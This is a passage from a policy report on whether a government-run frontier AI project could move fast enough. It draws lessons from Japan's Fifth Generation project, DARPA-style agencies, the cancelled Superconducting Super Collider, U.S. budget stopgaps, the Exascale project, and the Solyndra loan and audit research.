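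ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core function of future computers. The institute therefore built everything on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, the computer tries one rule and, if it fails, goes back and tries the next.

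National pride had something to do with the choice. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), by Carl Hewitt, MITI wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology, and Prolog had grown up mainly outside the United States. (Hewitt was a longtime critic of logic programming, so his is not a neutral account.)

MITI was also betting on parallel computers, and the two bets conflicted. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the project changed languages when it had to combine them. The new languages used "committed choice", in which the computer runs the first rule whose entry condition holds and gives up on the alternatives. This makes it easier to coordinate many processors, but it removes the automatic search through alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for AI. According to Hewitt, ICOT's compilers, the programs that turn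 code into machine instructions, also performed far worse than ones descended from an older language, Simula.

ICOT built a system that Japan's IPSJ Computer Museum describes as the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. But very few buyers wanted a computer specifically for that. Companies such as Sun and Intel sold general-purpose machines in large numbers, which paid for steadily faster designs, and their ordinary workstations soon outperformed ICOT's specialized ones. DARPA made the same mistake on a smaller scale when it bought researchers specialized machines for LISP, an AI programming language, just as the field was moving to workstations.

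*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with a line of research into parallel languages and with training a generation of Japanese researchers, and an evaluator in the *ICOT Evaluation Report* mentions new ties between companies and universities. These are good returns on a modest investment, since the project never cost as much as 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research in a year, but they fall short of MITI's hope of leapfrogging IBM.

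The Fifth Generation failed despite stable funding and a clear plan because its central technical bet was wrong. DARPA's managers changed direction so often that they wasted a lot of work, but they were able to shift money from expert systems to parallel computers. A state AI project with a long, fixed plan would also risk committing to the wrong technology. A government that had settled on a ten-year design in 2015 would have missed the transformer, the 2017 invention behind nearly all of today's language models.

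### How an ARPA-style agency works

DARPA's structure lets it change direction, and governments have copied the agency many times. An ARPA-style agency (ARPA was DARPA's original name) is a small public research funder whose program managers serve short terms and choose projects with wide discretion. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019), the two key elements are flexible administration and program directors with the authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively.

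DARPA hires a scientist or engineer from a university or company as a program manager, usually for three to five years. Special hiring authority lets it skip much of the normal civil-service process and pay more. The manager talks to researchers, finds a problem that looks solvable and proposes a program with a definite technical goal. Approval generally takes only an office director and the head of the agency. Outside experts may advise on the proposals that come in, but the manager recommends the winners and can back an idea that a committee would have rejected. Some of the agreements are "other transactions", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The manager then checks each team's results against milestones, stops funding the teams that fall behind and moves the money elsewhere. In Strategic Computing, Squires did this by making small grants easy to get and giving larger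 ones only to teams whose designs had worked and could be scaled up. When a manager's term ends, the successor can drop old projects more easily because their own reputation doesn't depend on them.

The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) reports that Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, sees empowering program managers as a big part of why the agency works. The person who designs the research also controls the money, as is normal in a company.

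Strategic Computing was an awkward fit for this kind of agency. Short terms work well for separate projects, where one can fail without harming the others. But the layers of Kahn's pyramid had to fit together over ten years, and the people who knew how they were meant to do so kept leaving. The two managers who understood this problem best, Kahn and Squires, each spent at least ten years at DARPA, much longer than managers are supposed to stay under this model.

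DARPA also has more red tape than its reputation suggests. When it commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the program's history, their contract took eight months to settle and went through a Navy office and a private company before reaching their university. They concluded that DARPA had simply contracted out its bureaucracy.

### Evidence and copies

DARPA's famous successes, such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, are weaker evidence for the DARPA model than they look, because an agency that backs hundreds of high-risk projects will have some. Roland and Shiman mention a failure rate of perhaps 85 percent.

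ARPA-E, the Energy Department's copy of DARPA, allows a better test. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, startups funded by another government program and other clean-energy startups. The ARPA-E companies patented more than every comparison group, and at roughly twice the rate of other clean-energy startups. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but had no clear advantage over the average clean-energy startup in raising money, surviving or finding a buyer. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may simply be good at spotting companies that were going to patent a lot anyway, though that is a useful ability in a funding agency.

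Some agencies modeled on DARPA never got the freedom or money that the model depends on. HSARPA, which Congress created for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, lacked DARPA's independence over budgets and staff. Congress authorized a version for transportation, ARPA-I, in 2021 and then gave it only a few million dollars. ARPA-H, the health version, started in 2022 and was soon receiving about $1.5 billion a year. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* (2021) described the plan as a close imitation of DARPA, with a limited term for the director and the power to start and stop projects on short notice. In February 2025 the new administration dismissed ARPA-H's first director. The short chain of command that helps an agency act quickly also lets a new government quickly change its direction.

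Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, opened in 2023 with £800 million and is exempt from the usual public procurement rules. Its second chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously ran one of DARPA's offices. Germany modelled its agency, SPRIND, on DARPA in 2019 but kept it under ordinary federal controls on pay and investment. Parliament loosened these only at the end of 2023, giving SPRIND some of the freedom that makes DARPA worth copying.

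### Could the model scale up to frontier AI?

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model belongs in mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves" within an inefficient innovation system. Technologies usually follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A nascent S-curve is still in the first slow stage, when private investors tend to stay away. Large language models have left that stage, and investors are funding them heavily. On this account, an ARPA-style agency would be the wrong body to train the next frontier model but a good one to try approaches that the labs neglect. ARIA does this on a small scale, with a program of a little over £40 million to find ways to make AI computing a thousand times cheaper.

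Cost is another obstacle. Strategic Computing began with twelve program managers and spent an average of $100 million a year on everything from chips to battle management. DARPA's budget is now around $4 billion a year, spread over every field of military technology, and a single large AI data center can cost several times that. These agencies pay outside teams and own almost no laboratories. An agency that had to spend tens of billions of dollars on its own machines would need purchasing staff, construction managers and guards, and probably the extra layers of approval that its founders had tried to avoid.

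DARPA did support one shared facility in Strategic Computing, a chip-making service called MOSIS. Researchers sent in their designs electronically, the service combined many of them on one silicon wafer to share the cost, and outside factories made the chips. The idea came from a course Conway taught at MIT, where students got back chips of their own design within weeks. Roland and Shiman rank this kind of infrastructure among the program's clearest successes, and say that DARPA quietly kept MOSIS going although it didn't fit the agency's model. A government could similarly give university researchers time on AI chips, for far less than the cost of competing with the frontier labs.

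## The Superconducting Super Collider: annual budgets and the risk of cancellation

Congress cut Strategic Computing's budget in 1986, but the program still ran for ten years. The Superconducting Super Collider cost far more and ended after less than seven. It was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, a 54-mile ring of magnets in a tunnel under Texas. It would smash beams of protons together so physicists could study the debris. President Reagan approved it in January 1987. By the time Congress canceled it in October 1993, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Contractors had finished 14.5 miles of tunnel.

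### Rising estimates and short budgets

A 1982 estimate put the cost of the collider at $2 billion to $3 billion. The estimate was $4.4 billion when Reagan approved the project, $5.9 billion two years later and $8.25 billion in January 1991. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider’s Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, that the 1991 figure left out $1.2 billion of known costs. Meanwhile, the expected completion date had moved from 1996 to 1999 and was moving to about 2003.

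The physicists were responsible for part of the increase. In late 1989 they learned that ensuring the design would work as intended would cost roughly $2 billion more. Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested saving several hundred million dollars by building a slightly less powerful machine, but almost everyone else refused. In *A Bridge Too Far*, the historian Riordan (2016) argues that they refused partly for political reasons, because a weaker machine would have looked too much like the one that CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning.

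Congress also raised the project's total cost by limiting annual spending. The Energy Department requested $650 million for 1993 and got $517 million. The project director calculated that the $133 million shortfall would add $200 million to the final bill and six months to the schedule unless Congress made it up the next year, according to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993). During delays, the laboratory still had to pay its staff and rent, and prices kept rising. A full year's delay would cost about $400 million.

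At GAO's request, the laboratory calculated the effect of capping annual federal funding. At $650 million a year, the collider would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. At $550 million a year, it would never be finished, because after 2000 overhead and inflation would use up most of the money. The new Clinton administration nevertheless planned to spend $551 million in 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years, with a large increase promised for 1998. The Energy Department estimated that this plan would add three years and about $2 billion to the project. If an AI project were funded this slowly, the chips it bought in its first year would also be out of date before the last ones arrived.

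### How the House turned against it

Twenty-five states competed for the collider, so for a while a large part of Congress had a local reason to support it. In November 1988, the day after George H. W. Bush, a Texan, was elected president, the Energy Department announced that Texas had won. In an essay that Jacobs (2012) quotes, the physicist Steven Weinberg recalled a senator predicting that the collider's hundred supporters in the Senate would fall to two once the department chose a site, and Weinberg thought this wasn't far wrong.

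The votes fit this story only loosely. In 1989, after Texas was chosen, the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction. The Senate never turned against the collider, voting to keep it by 62 to 32 in August 1992 and by 57 to 42 in September 1993, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Back from the Precipice* (1993). The House changed its mind. In June 1992 it voted to kill the project by a margin of about fifty, but in September it accepted a compromise bill that contained the $517 million. In June 1993 it voted 280 to 150 to end the project. The Senate restored the money, the House voted against it again by 282 to 143, and negotiators from the two chambers gave up the project on October 21.

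Losing the other states' support mattered most once money was tight. The 1992 election had brought in 114 new House members, many of whom had promised to cut the deficit. Of the 113 who voted on the collider, 81 opposed it, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). The Energy Department had also counted on $1.7 billion from foreign governments, but by January 1993 it was confident of only $400 million. The laboratory boasted of 20,000 orders in 46 states, but most were small. In the same week that the House voted against the collider in June 1993, it spared the space station by one vote (AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993)). The station had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places. An AI project that moved its researchers to one secure site, as Aschenbrenner expects, would have to make up for concentrating jobs there by spreading its contracts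 around.

Supporters had hoped that the money already spent would protect the project. A GAO witness also told Congress in 1992 that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew (*Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*). Congress instead wrote off $2 billion and set aside another $640 million for an orderly shutdown. The laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people. Jim Siegrist, one of its senior physicists, had given up a professorship at Berkeley and moved his family to Texas. He told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he knew the money had to come every year, but that Congress had made a commitment in 1990. A government recruiting researchers for an AI project would have to persuade them that its commitment was firmer.

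A project that can be built quickly is less likely to be canceled before it is finished. If the chance of cancellation is 10% each year, a program has a 73% chance of surviving three years and a 35% chance of surviving ten. The collider needed about ten years of construction funding, while a large AI data center takes perhaps two or three years to build. But a frontier AI program would have to keep buying new machines to stay at the frontier, so Congress could still cancel it after the first data center was finished.

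### Physicists and project controls

URA, a nonprofit association of universities, ran the collider laboratory under a contract that required it to use a "Cost and Schedule Control System". Such a system compares the value of the work finished each month with its actual cost and with the value of the work planned. If a builder was supposed to dig $10 million worth of tunnel in a month but dug $7 million worth and spent $8 million doing it, the system would show the tunnel $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget.

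URA treated this as a low priority. GAO did not expect a usable forecast of the total cost before July 1993, four and a half years after URA won the contract. In the meantime URA's accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, when prompt recording of known cost increases would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million. The main construction contractor was 51% over budget on the work it had done. (Energy Department officials objected that it was too early to read much into the trend.)

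James Watkins, the energy secretary and a retired admiral, did not trust academics to run a project of this size. He brought in Edward Siskin, a former construction executive, over URA's objections, and set up a local office of about a hundred people to oversee the laboratory. Many of the engineers came from the shrinking defense industry and regarded strict cost controls as normal, but the physicists were used to settling such matters among themselves. The laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, reportedly called the department's oversight "the revenge of the C students". URA complained of too much supervision, but Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress there had been too little and sent another 30 people to investigate.

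The physicists had a point about the layers of supervision, but they were wrong about the control system, because a laboratory that has to defend its budget every year needs to know what it has spent. Riordan writes that Siskin and a new project manager, the physicist John Rees, got the system working after 1992, but by then Congress had decided the project was out of control.

Overspending alone didn't cause the collider's cancellation. The cost estimate for CERN's rival machine, the Large Hadron Collider, rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and CERN still finished it. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), their history of the American collider, Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb credit CERN's experienced team, its existing site, and the one physicist who managed the project throughout. They also credit its oversight by a council of member governments that usually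 works by consensus, which spared the project a yearly fight over its survival. When a large overrun came to light in 2001, the council dealt with it.

But the European machine was slow. It started up in 2008, twelve years after its approval, and only in 2012 did physicists use it to find the Higgs boson, which both machines were meant to look for. Secure funding kept the project going, but at a pace that would be useless in frontier AI.

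### From request to spending

Every large federal program goes through the same budget process as the collider. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends. An agency that wanted to start an AI data center in fiscal 2029 would go through roughly these steps.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | The agency's offices work out what they want |
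| September 2027 | The agency sends its request to the White House budget office |
| November 2027 | The budget office replies with changes, which the agency can appeal |
| February 2028 | The president sends a budget to Congress |
| Spring and summer 2028 | Committees in both chambers hold hearings and write twelve spending bills |
| By October 1, 2028 | Both chambers pass the same bills and the president signs them, if all goes well |
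| From October 2028 | The budget office releases the money in stages and the agency can sign contracts |

This takes about eighteen months when nothing goes wrong, and the agency still has to choose a supplier afterward. It would have to specify in spring 2027 what computers it needed for models several generations away. A private lab can make the same decision the month before it signs the contract.

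The annual budget process allows some flexibility. Agencies can move some money between projects, often after asking congressional committees, and Congress can pass an extra spending bill in an emergency. Much of the Energy Department's science money doesn't expire at the end of the year, so a laboratory can save some for later. None of this helps a fast-growing program much, since it has no spare money to move or save.

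### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Congress seldom passes its annual spending bills on time. It passed at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 46 fiscal years covered by GAO's *Selected Agencies and Programs Used Strategies to Manage Constraints of Continuing Resolutions*. GAO had earlier counted between two and 21 continuing resolutions in every year from 1999 on.

Fiscal 2027 is typical. On September 1, 2026, Congress passed a stopgap funding bill that runs until December 11. It holds agencies to their 2026 rate of spending, and Section 104 bars "new starts", activities that had no funding the year before (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026). At the end of November, neither chamber had finished the regular bills, and the administration had reportedly suggested another extension to March 31 (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid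 US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

An extension to March 31 would cover half the fiscal year. An AI program that spent $10 billion on computing last year and planned to spend $20 billion this year would spend $5 billion in those six months. If Congress then approved the full budget, the program would spend $10 billion in the second six months at its planned rate, for a total of $15 billion. It could legally spend the remaining $5 billion too, but only by buying three times as fast as it did in the first half of the year. Under the stopgap, the program could keep renting the machines it already has but could not begin new contracts, so work on a new data center would start six months late regardless of how much money arrived in April.

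Uncertainty about what "new" means can also cause delay. *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction*, a study of how stopgaps affect federal purchasing, mentions several court cases about what counts as a new start and notes that agencies may check even legally permitted purchases more closely.

Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call "anomalies". The White House has requested one for Golden Dome, its missile defense program. A president who cared enough about an AI project could also request one, and might well get it.

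The costs that auditors have managed to measure are fairly small. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2009) reports GAO's finding that a stopgap funding bill delayed the contract for one West Virginia prison and added about $5.4 million to its price. Other agencies left jobs unfilled or had to ask for bids a second time. Agencies have also learned to sign contracts later in the year, when a stopgap is less likely. These habits suit an agency whose work hardly changes from year to year, but they would do much more harm to a program trying to double in size.

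If Congress doesn't pass even a stopgap, agencies without money must stop all work except tasks such as protecting life and property. The longest US shutdown lasted 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. During that shutdown, the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons sent about 1,400 of its own employees home, while the contractors who run its laboratories used money left over from earlier to keep working. Funding for some agencies lapsed twice more in 2026, and Trapnell notes that a lapse in December would be the third of the year. A contractor-operated AI laboratory could probably keep working through a shutdown of a few weeks, but a civil-service agency would have to argue that its training runs were essential to continue them.

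### How the Exascale Computing Project survived

The Energy Department has built expensive computers under these same rules. Its Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 until about the end of 2023 and cost $1.8 billion. It aimed to prepare software and hardware for machines that can do a billion billion calculations a second. The project began under President Obama and continued under Presidents Trump and Biden. In his first full budget, Trump proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by about 17% but requested more money for exascale computing. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass the exascale mark on the standard public ranking. Aurora in Illinois and El Capitan in California followed, and researchers have since trained language models on machines of this class.

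The project had several advantages over the collider. Six existing national laboratories led it, in California, Illinois, New Mexico and Tennessee. For much of this time, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote its budget, and Dianne Feinstein of California was the senior Democrat. The project served the nuclear weapons program, which has relied on simulation since the last American test explosion in 1992. China also had the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2018, which gave members of both parties a reason to fund the project.

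The US exascale supercomputing program was also easy to divide up. The Exascale Computing Project paid for software and for research at chip companies, while the Department of Energy bought each supercomputer separately, for up to about $600 million. Trouble with Intel's chips delayed Aurora by years but did not hold up Frontier. Each of the three supercomputers was useful without the others, whereas a collider is useless until it is finished. AI data centers are like the supercomputers in this respect, and a government could build them one at a time.

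Size may have mattered more than any of this. Riordan thinks that an upgrade at an existing laboratory for less than $1 billion would probably have survived in the 1980s, and the exascale machines were upgrades of that kind. The exascale project cost about $250 million a year, half the collider's 1993 budget even before adjusting for inflation. Few members of Congress had reason to notice it, but they would notice a program costing tens of billions of dollars a year. The project also wasn't especially quick, since officials had once hoped to have an exascale machine by about 2018.

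### Longer-term money

In January 1993 Watkins recommended that Congress provide the collider's remaining $5.5 billion all at once. Congress didn't, but it has sometimes made long commitments. A multiyear appropriation lets an agency commit money over several years. In 2022 Congress used one to provide $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories over five years. An advance appropriation becomes available in a later year than the one the spending bill covers. Veterans' hospitals get most of their money this way so that they can stay open during a shutdown. A revolving fund lets an agency spend what it earns without a new vote. A state AI agency could use one by charging other agencies for computing time, though Congress would still need to pay for the first machines.

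Congress has good reasons to be sparing with multiyear funding. The full amount generally counts against the budget as soon as it becomes available, so $5.5 billion for the collider in 1994 would have displaced a lot of other spending. Legislators also use the yearly vote to make agencies answer their questions. GAO warned that even the full sum would not guarantee that the collider was finished on time and within budget, and Congress would have had less power to respond to delays or overruns if it had paid in advance. With AI, yearly votes would also let members refuse to fund a project's next training run if they thought the project had become dangerous. Even when Congress does approve multiyear funding, a later Congress can take it back. In July 2025, Congress canceled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting for the following two years.

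Private labs can lose their funding too. Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic in case investors abandon them. Telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt when investors lost faith after 2000. But a lab that loses one investor can look for another, and if the lab fails, a rival can hire its staff and buy its machines within months. A federal agency can get its main budget only from Congress. After the collider was cancelled, its site stood mostly empty for years. Investors bought it in 2006 and tried unsuccessfully to market it as a data center, and a chemical company took it over in 2012.

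Public funding would be an advantage if it continued when private investors panicked, but it fell during the one AI slump that both sectors have been through. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time as the market for expert systems and specialized AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s.

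## Solyndra: audits, hearings and official caution

Unlike the Super Collider, which Congress killed by cutting off its money, the Energy Department's loan office had money it was not using. In early 2013 it had authority to lend or guarantee about $51 billion more, but it had not closed a deal since September 2011, the month Solyndra, a solar panel company it had backed, went bankrupt. The usual explanation is that officials had become afraid of backing another failure.

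### The loan and the investigations

Congress set up the loan guarantee program in 2005 for energy technologies too new for ordinary lenders. The Department of Energy promised to repay the lender if the borrower couldn't. Each borrower had to cover the government's expected loss up front. By early 2009 the department hadn't guaranteed any loans. The stimulus law of February 2009 provided public money for those expected losses, but only for deals that closed by September 30, 2011.

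Solyndra made cylindrical solar panels in Fremont, California. In September 2009 it received the program's first guarantee, for a $535 million loan from a Treasury-run bank. The price of Chinese panels then fell steeply, and Solyndra ran short of cash. In February 2011 private investors put in another $75 million on condition that they be repaid before the government, according to IJGlobal's *Bankruptcies and investigations cloud DoE loan sunset*. White House budget officials first called the deal a modification of the loan, which would have required a new estimate of the loan's cost, but changed their minds after the department objected. In September 2011 Solyndra laid off 1,100 workers and filed for bankruptcy. By then the government had paid out more than $500 million.

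FBI agents searched Solyndra's offices within days. Its two top executives refused to answer questions before a House subcommittee, and the energy secretary, Steven Chu, later defended the loan there for hours. President Obama had toured the factory, so his opponent Mitt Romney held a campaign event outside it in 2012. The White House ordered an outside review of the entire loan portfolio.

The longest inquiry ended six years after the guarantee with the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). The inspector general concluded that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, and that officials had missed several chances to notice. The Washington Times (2015) reported that investigators also thought political pressure may have led officials to cut corners. The Justice Department decided not to bring criminal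 charges.

### Did Solyndra stop the lending?

The timing suggests that Solyndra's bankruptcy made officials more cautious about lending, but the stimulus program's deadline fell in the same month. The department rushed to close deals before the deadline, and afterward most borrowers again had to cover the expected loss themselves, so lending would probably have dropped even if Solyndra had thrived.

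The office's other program, which lends to makers of fuel-efficient vehicles, is a better test because its money had no deadline. It still had $16.6 billion to lend and $4.2 billion to cover expected losses, yet GAO's *Department of Energy* (2013) found that officials were not actively considering any applications. Most of the applicants and manufacturers that GAO interviewed thought the program was more trouble than it was worth. They mentioned its restrictive terms and reporting requirements, and the bad publicity around the department's loans, according to WTOP's *Much of Obama clean energy aid to go unspent, negative publicity blamed* (2013). But the program made its last loan in March 2011, six months before Solyndra failed. The department had also shelved some applications because the technology wasn't ready or the owners had put in too little of their own money.

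The office then went 18 months without a permanent head. In 2014 it guaranteed loans for a nuclear plant in Georgia, which accounted for nearly all its new lending until 2022. Its total commitments rose only from $27.9 billion in 2014 to $32.1 billion in 2021, according to the DOE Loan Programs Office's *Annual Portfolio Status Report FY 2023*. For four of those years, President Trump proposed closing the programs. Lending picked up after Congress expanded the office's powers in 2021 and 2022.

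The deadline probably explains why lending stopped when it did. Fear of another Solyndra is a plausible reason lending took so long to restart, though nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

### Five defaults among 34 loans

The portfolio as a whole did well. By November 2014 the office had 34 loans and guarantees worth about $28 billion, and five had defaulted. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) puts the cost of the defaults at $807 million, or 2.9% of the money committed. Congress had set aside $4.6 billion for expected losses on these loans, and by 2014 the department expected the whole portfolio to cost less than half of that. By 2023 the office had written off about 3% of the $33 billion it had paid out.

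Tesla, the electric car company, repaid its entire $465 million loan in May 2013, nine years early. It paid about $20 million in interest at the same time, according to Fortune's *Obama's energy loan program is no boondoggle after all* (2013). A venture capitalist who had bought shares in both Tesla and Solyndra would have made a fortune. The government had acted as a lender, so it would have needed the interest from more than twenty loans like Tesla's to make up for one Solyndra. (Some newspapers reported that the program would make a $5 billion profit. GAO pointed out that this figure was interest, before subtracting what the government itself paid to borrow the money.)

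The officials who approved the Tesla loan gained even less from it than the Treasury did. Nobody holds hearings to credit officials for a loan that a company repaid, but investigators read the emails of the officials behind the Solyndra loan.

This gives officials a reason to add reviews even when the reviews cost more than they save. Suppose one more review would cut the chance of losing $500 million from 5% to 4%, but would leave $600 million of AI chips idle for two months. The review saves $5 million on average, but if the chips lose a quarter of their value each year, the delay costs $25 million. Congress may question an official who skipped the review if the $500 million is lost, but it is unlikely to question an official who ordered the review about the two-month delay.

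Officials can also protect themselves by choosing safe projects. GAO found no defaults among the 21 energy projects that had long-term contracts or similar arrangements to sell their output. All five projects that defaulted lacked such arrangements, including two solar manufacturers and two car companies. An office that refused such risks would have avoided Solyndra, but it would also have turned down Tesla, which was a risky manufacturer too. Frontier AI projects look more like the manufacturers, because buyers don't sign 20-year contracts for the output of a model that may be obsolete within months.

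### Who checks, and when a project has to stop

An application to the loan office passes through four stages. Staff first check that it is complete and eligible, then examine the technology, finances and legal position in detail while they negotiate terms. The department then makes a conditional commitment, and at closing it verifies that the applicant has met the conditions. The White House budget office must also approve the estimated cost. An application can fail or stall at any stage before closing, and by early 2012 the department had guaranteed loans for only 7% of 460 applications, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012).

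Outside auditors have much less formal power to stop a project than officials inside the government do.

| Who checks | When | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own lawyers, security staff and reviewers | Before each approval | Can withhold a signature |
| White House budget office | Before a loan closes or an agency gets its money | Can withhold approval |
| Inspector general | Usually afterward | None, but the agency must respond to each finding |
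| GAO | Usually afterward | None, except that a bid protest can halt a contract |
| Congressional committees | At any time | Hearings, subpoenas and the yearly vote on funds |

Auditors therefore affect speed mostly through what officials do to prepare for them. Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on technology in the Obama White House, explains in *Culture eats policy* (2023) that politicians hold officials responsible for results, as when congressional committees held ten hearings in one month on the broken HealthCare.gov website. Inspectors general, GAO and the agency itself hold the same officials responsible for following procedure. Career officials worry more about procedure, because a violation can end their careers, while members of Congress can't fire or demote them.

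Pahlka's main example is the ground software for a new generation of GPS satellites. Engineers at the contractor, Raytheon, had to pass data through complicated software called an enterprise service bus, which made the data arrive too late to be useful. A simple standard method would have worked. The bus had appeared in some diagrams in a White House technology guide, and the Defense Department, the Air Force and the contracting officers had each copied it into their own documents in stricter terms, though no law required it. Dozens of people would have had to agree to remove it, and most of them couldn't judge whether it was needed.

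*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes the same process in computer security. Under federal law, software teams are supposed to choose the relevant security measures from a list of about 300. In practice, managers who don't understand the software insist on all 300, which can add months or even years and leaves less time to test whether the software is secure. This would slow a state AI lab that wrote new software every day much more than an agency that launches one website.

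These are stories from people who were frustrated with the system, and Pahlka doesn't try to measure how common they are.

### An experiment with auditors in Chile

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) provides better causal evidence, from Chile, on how audits changed the way public bodies bought goods and services. Chile's national auditor gave each body a secret score based on factors such as its budget and staff. Among medium-risk bodies, those above certain cutoffs were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. A hospital just above a cutoff was otherwise much like one just below it, so a difference in how they bought things afterward was probably due to the audits.

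Chile's government wanted its agencies to use open auctions, in which any qualified firm can bid, but those just above the cutoff put a share of their spending through auctions that was 7 to 9 percentage points lower. The share going through direct contracts, for which officials choose the supplier themselves, was 6 to 8 points higher. Officials justified over half of this extra direct contracting as an emergency. New suppliers won fewer contracts, and prices rose by 10% to 15% in the small group of products whose prices could be compared. Since the cutoff only raised the chance of an audit, the effect of an actual audit must have been larger, but the data are too thin to estimate how much larger. The effect had roughly halved by the second year.

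The auditor then agreed to carry out 18 more audits and record every check. Auditors made about 51 checks on the average auction and about 19 on the average direct contract. They found about 4.5 violations per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and were twice as likely to open a formal follow-up investigation into an auction as into a direct contract. Audited officials had learned that auctions, the procedure their government recommended, were the most likely to get them into trouble.

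Few of the 213 purchasing officers who answered a survey thought a violation was very likely to lead to dismissal or prosecution. The officers worried about reprimands, damaged careers and embarrassment, and 73% rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their pay. The audits took little of their time, a median of five hours.

This is good evidence that audits change officials' behavior in unintended ways, but not that they slow governments down. A direct contract takes fewer steps than an auction, so Chile's officials may well have bought things faster after an audit. Whether caution slows officials down depends on what the auditors check. By Pahlka's account, American reviewers ask why an official used an "other transaction" instead of the standard process, which makes the slower procedure safer for the official. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking fewer steps of the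 longer procedure and looking harder at the justification for using the shorter one. In the United States, a similar reform would mean asking officials to justify slow procedures as well as fast ones.

### What oversight is good for

Audits can also reduce corruption and waste. In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. In Brazil, Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption in a town by 8%. American inspectors general returned $18 for every dollar they cost in fiscal 2024, according to House Oversight Democrats (2025). That figure is less reliable because it includes possible savings that agencies may never collect and leaves out the cost of any delay.

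The Solyndra case partly supports more checking. As early as 2007, GAO warned that the department was rushing to invite applications before it had the policies and procedures to judge them. Solyndra then misled officials who were in a hurry. A state AI project would be buying unproven technology under similar pressure, and some of the companies eager to sell it would probably exaggerate what their chips or models could do.

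Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, nevertheless thinks that Americans have too much faith in procedure. People commonly defend the legal steps that agencies must complete before they act by saying that these steps make powerful agencies legitimate in the public's eyes and keep industries from capturing their regulators. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argues that both defenses are exaggerated and that procedure can make both problems worse. It can undermine legitimacy, for example, because the public may also judge an agency by whether it gets anything done. Republicans in Congress have proposed extra procedures to slow regulation, and Democrats objected that the procedures would do exactly that. Bagley asks why Democrats don't then conclude that removing existing procedures would speed agencies up.

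Bagley writes mainly about regulation, where opponents can use each procedural step to delay a rule they dislike. His argument applies less directly to a laboratory that only has to buy computers and train models. He also accepts that procedure has some role, and that Congress and the president could still restrain an agency with fewer rules to follow.

The argument from consent seems stronger for AI than for solar panels. Many people would distrust a government that was building very powerful AI, especially in secret, and independent inspectors could give them some reason to accept the program. An audit that delays the program by a month might be worth it if the program would otherwise be cancelled.

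### Has weaker oversight made agencies faster?

In late January 2025 President Trump fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies (Kofsky and Prince, *Inspector general vacancies after Trump firings draw questions about agency oversight*, 2025). Most of the posts stayed empty for more than eight months. In the first half of fiscal 2026, inspectors general in cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). Between December 2024 and May 2026, the average office lost 19% of its staff.

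If agencies were slow mainly because they feared inspectors general, they should have become faster. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did, and it would be hard to tell, because the administration was also cutting the agencies' own staff and the shutdowns stopped much of their work.

The firings may not have made much difference to speed. Investigators were still examining the Solyndra loan six years after officials approved it, and an official who approves a risky contract in 2026 may likewise have to defend it to a new inspector general or a hostile Congress in 2030. GAO and the congressional committees also remain. In Pahlka's examples, the people who held up the work were mostly inside the agency, where each of them could refuse to sign. An AI project would probably gain more speed by requiring fewer signatures, as ARPA-style agencies do, than by removing the auditors who review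 decisions afterward.

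## The Pentagon's cloud contract: how procurement rules cost years

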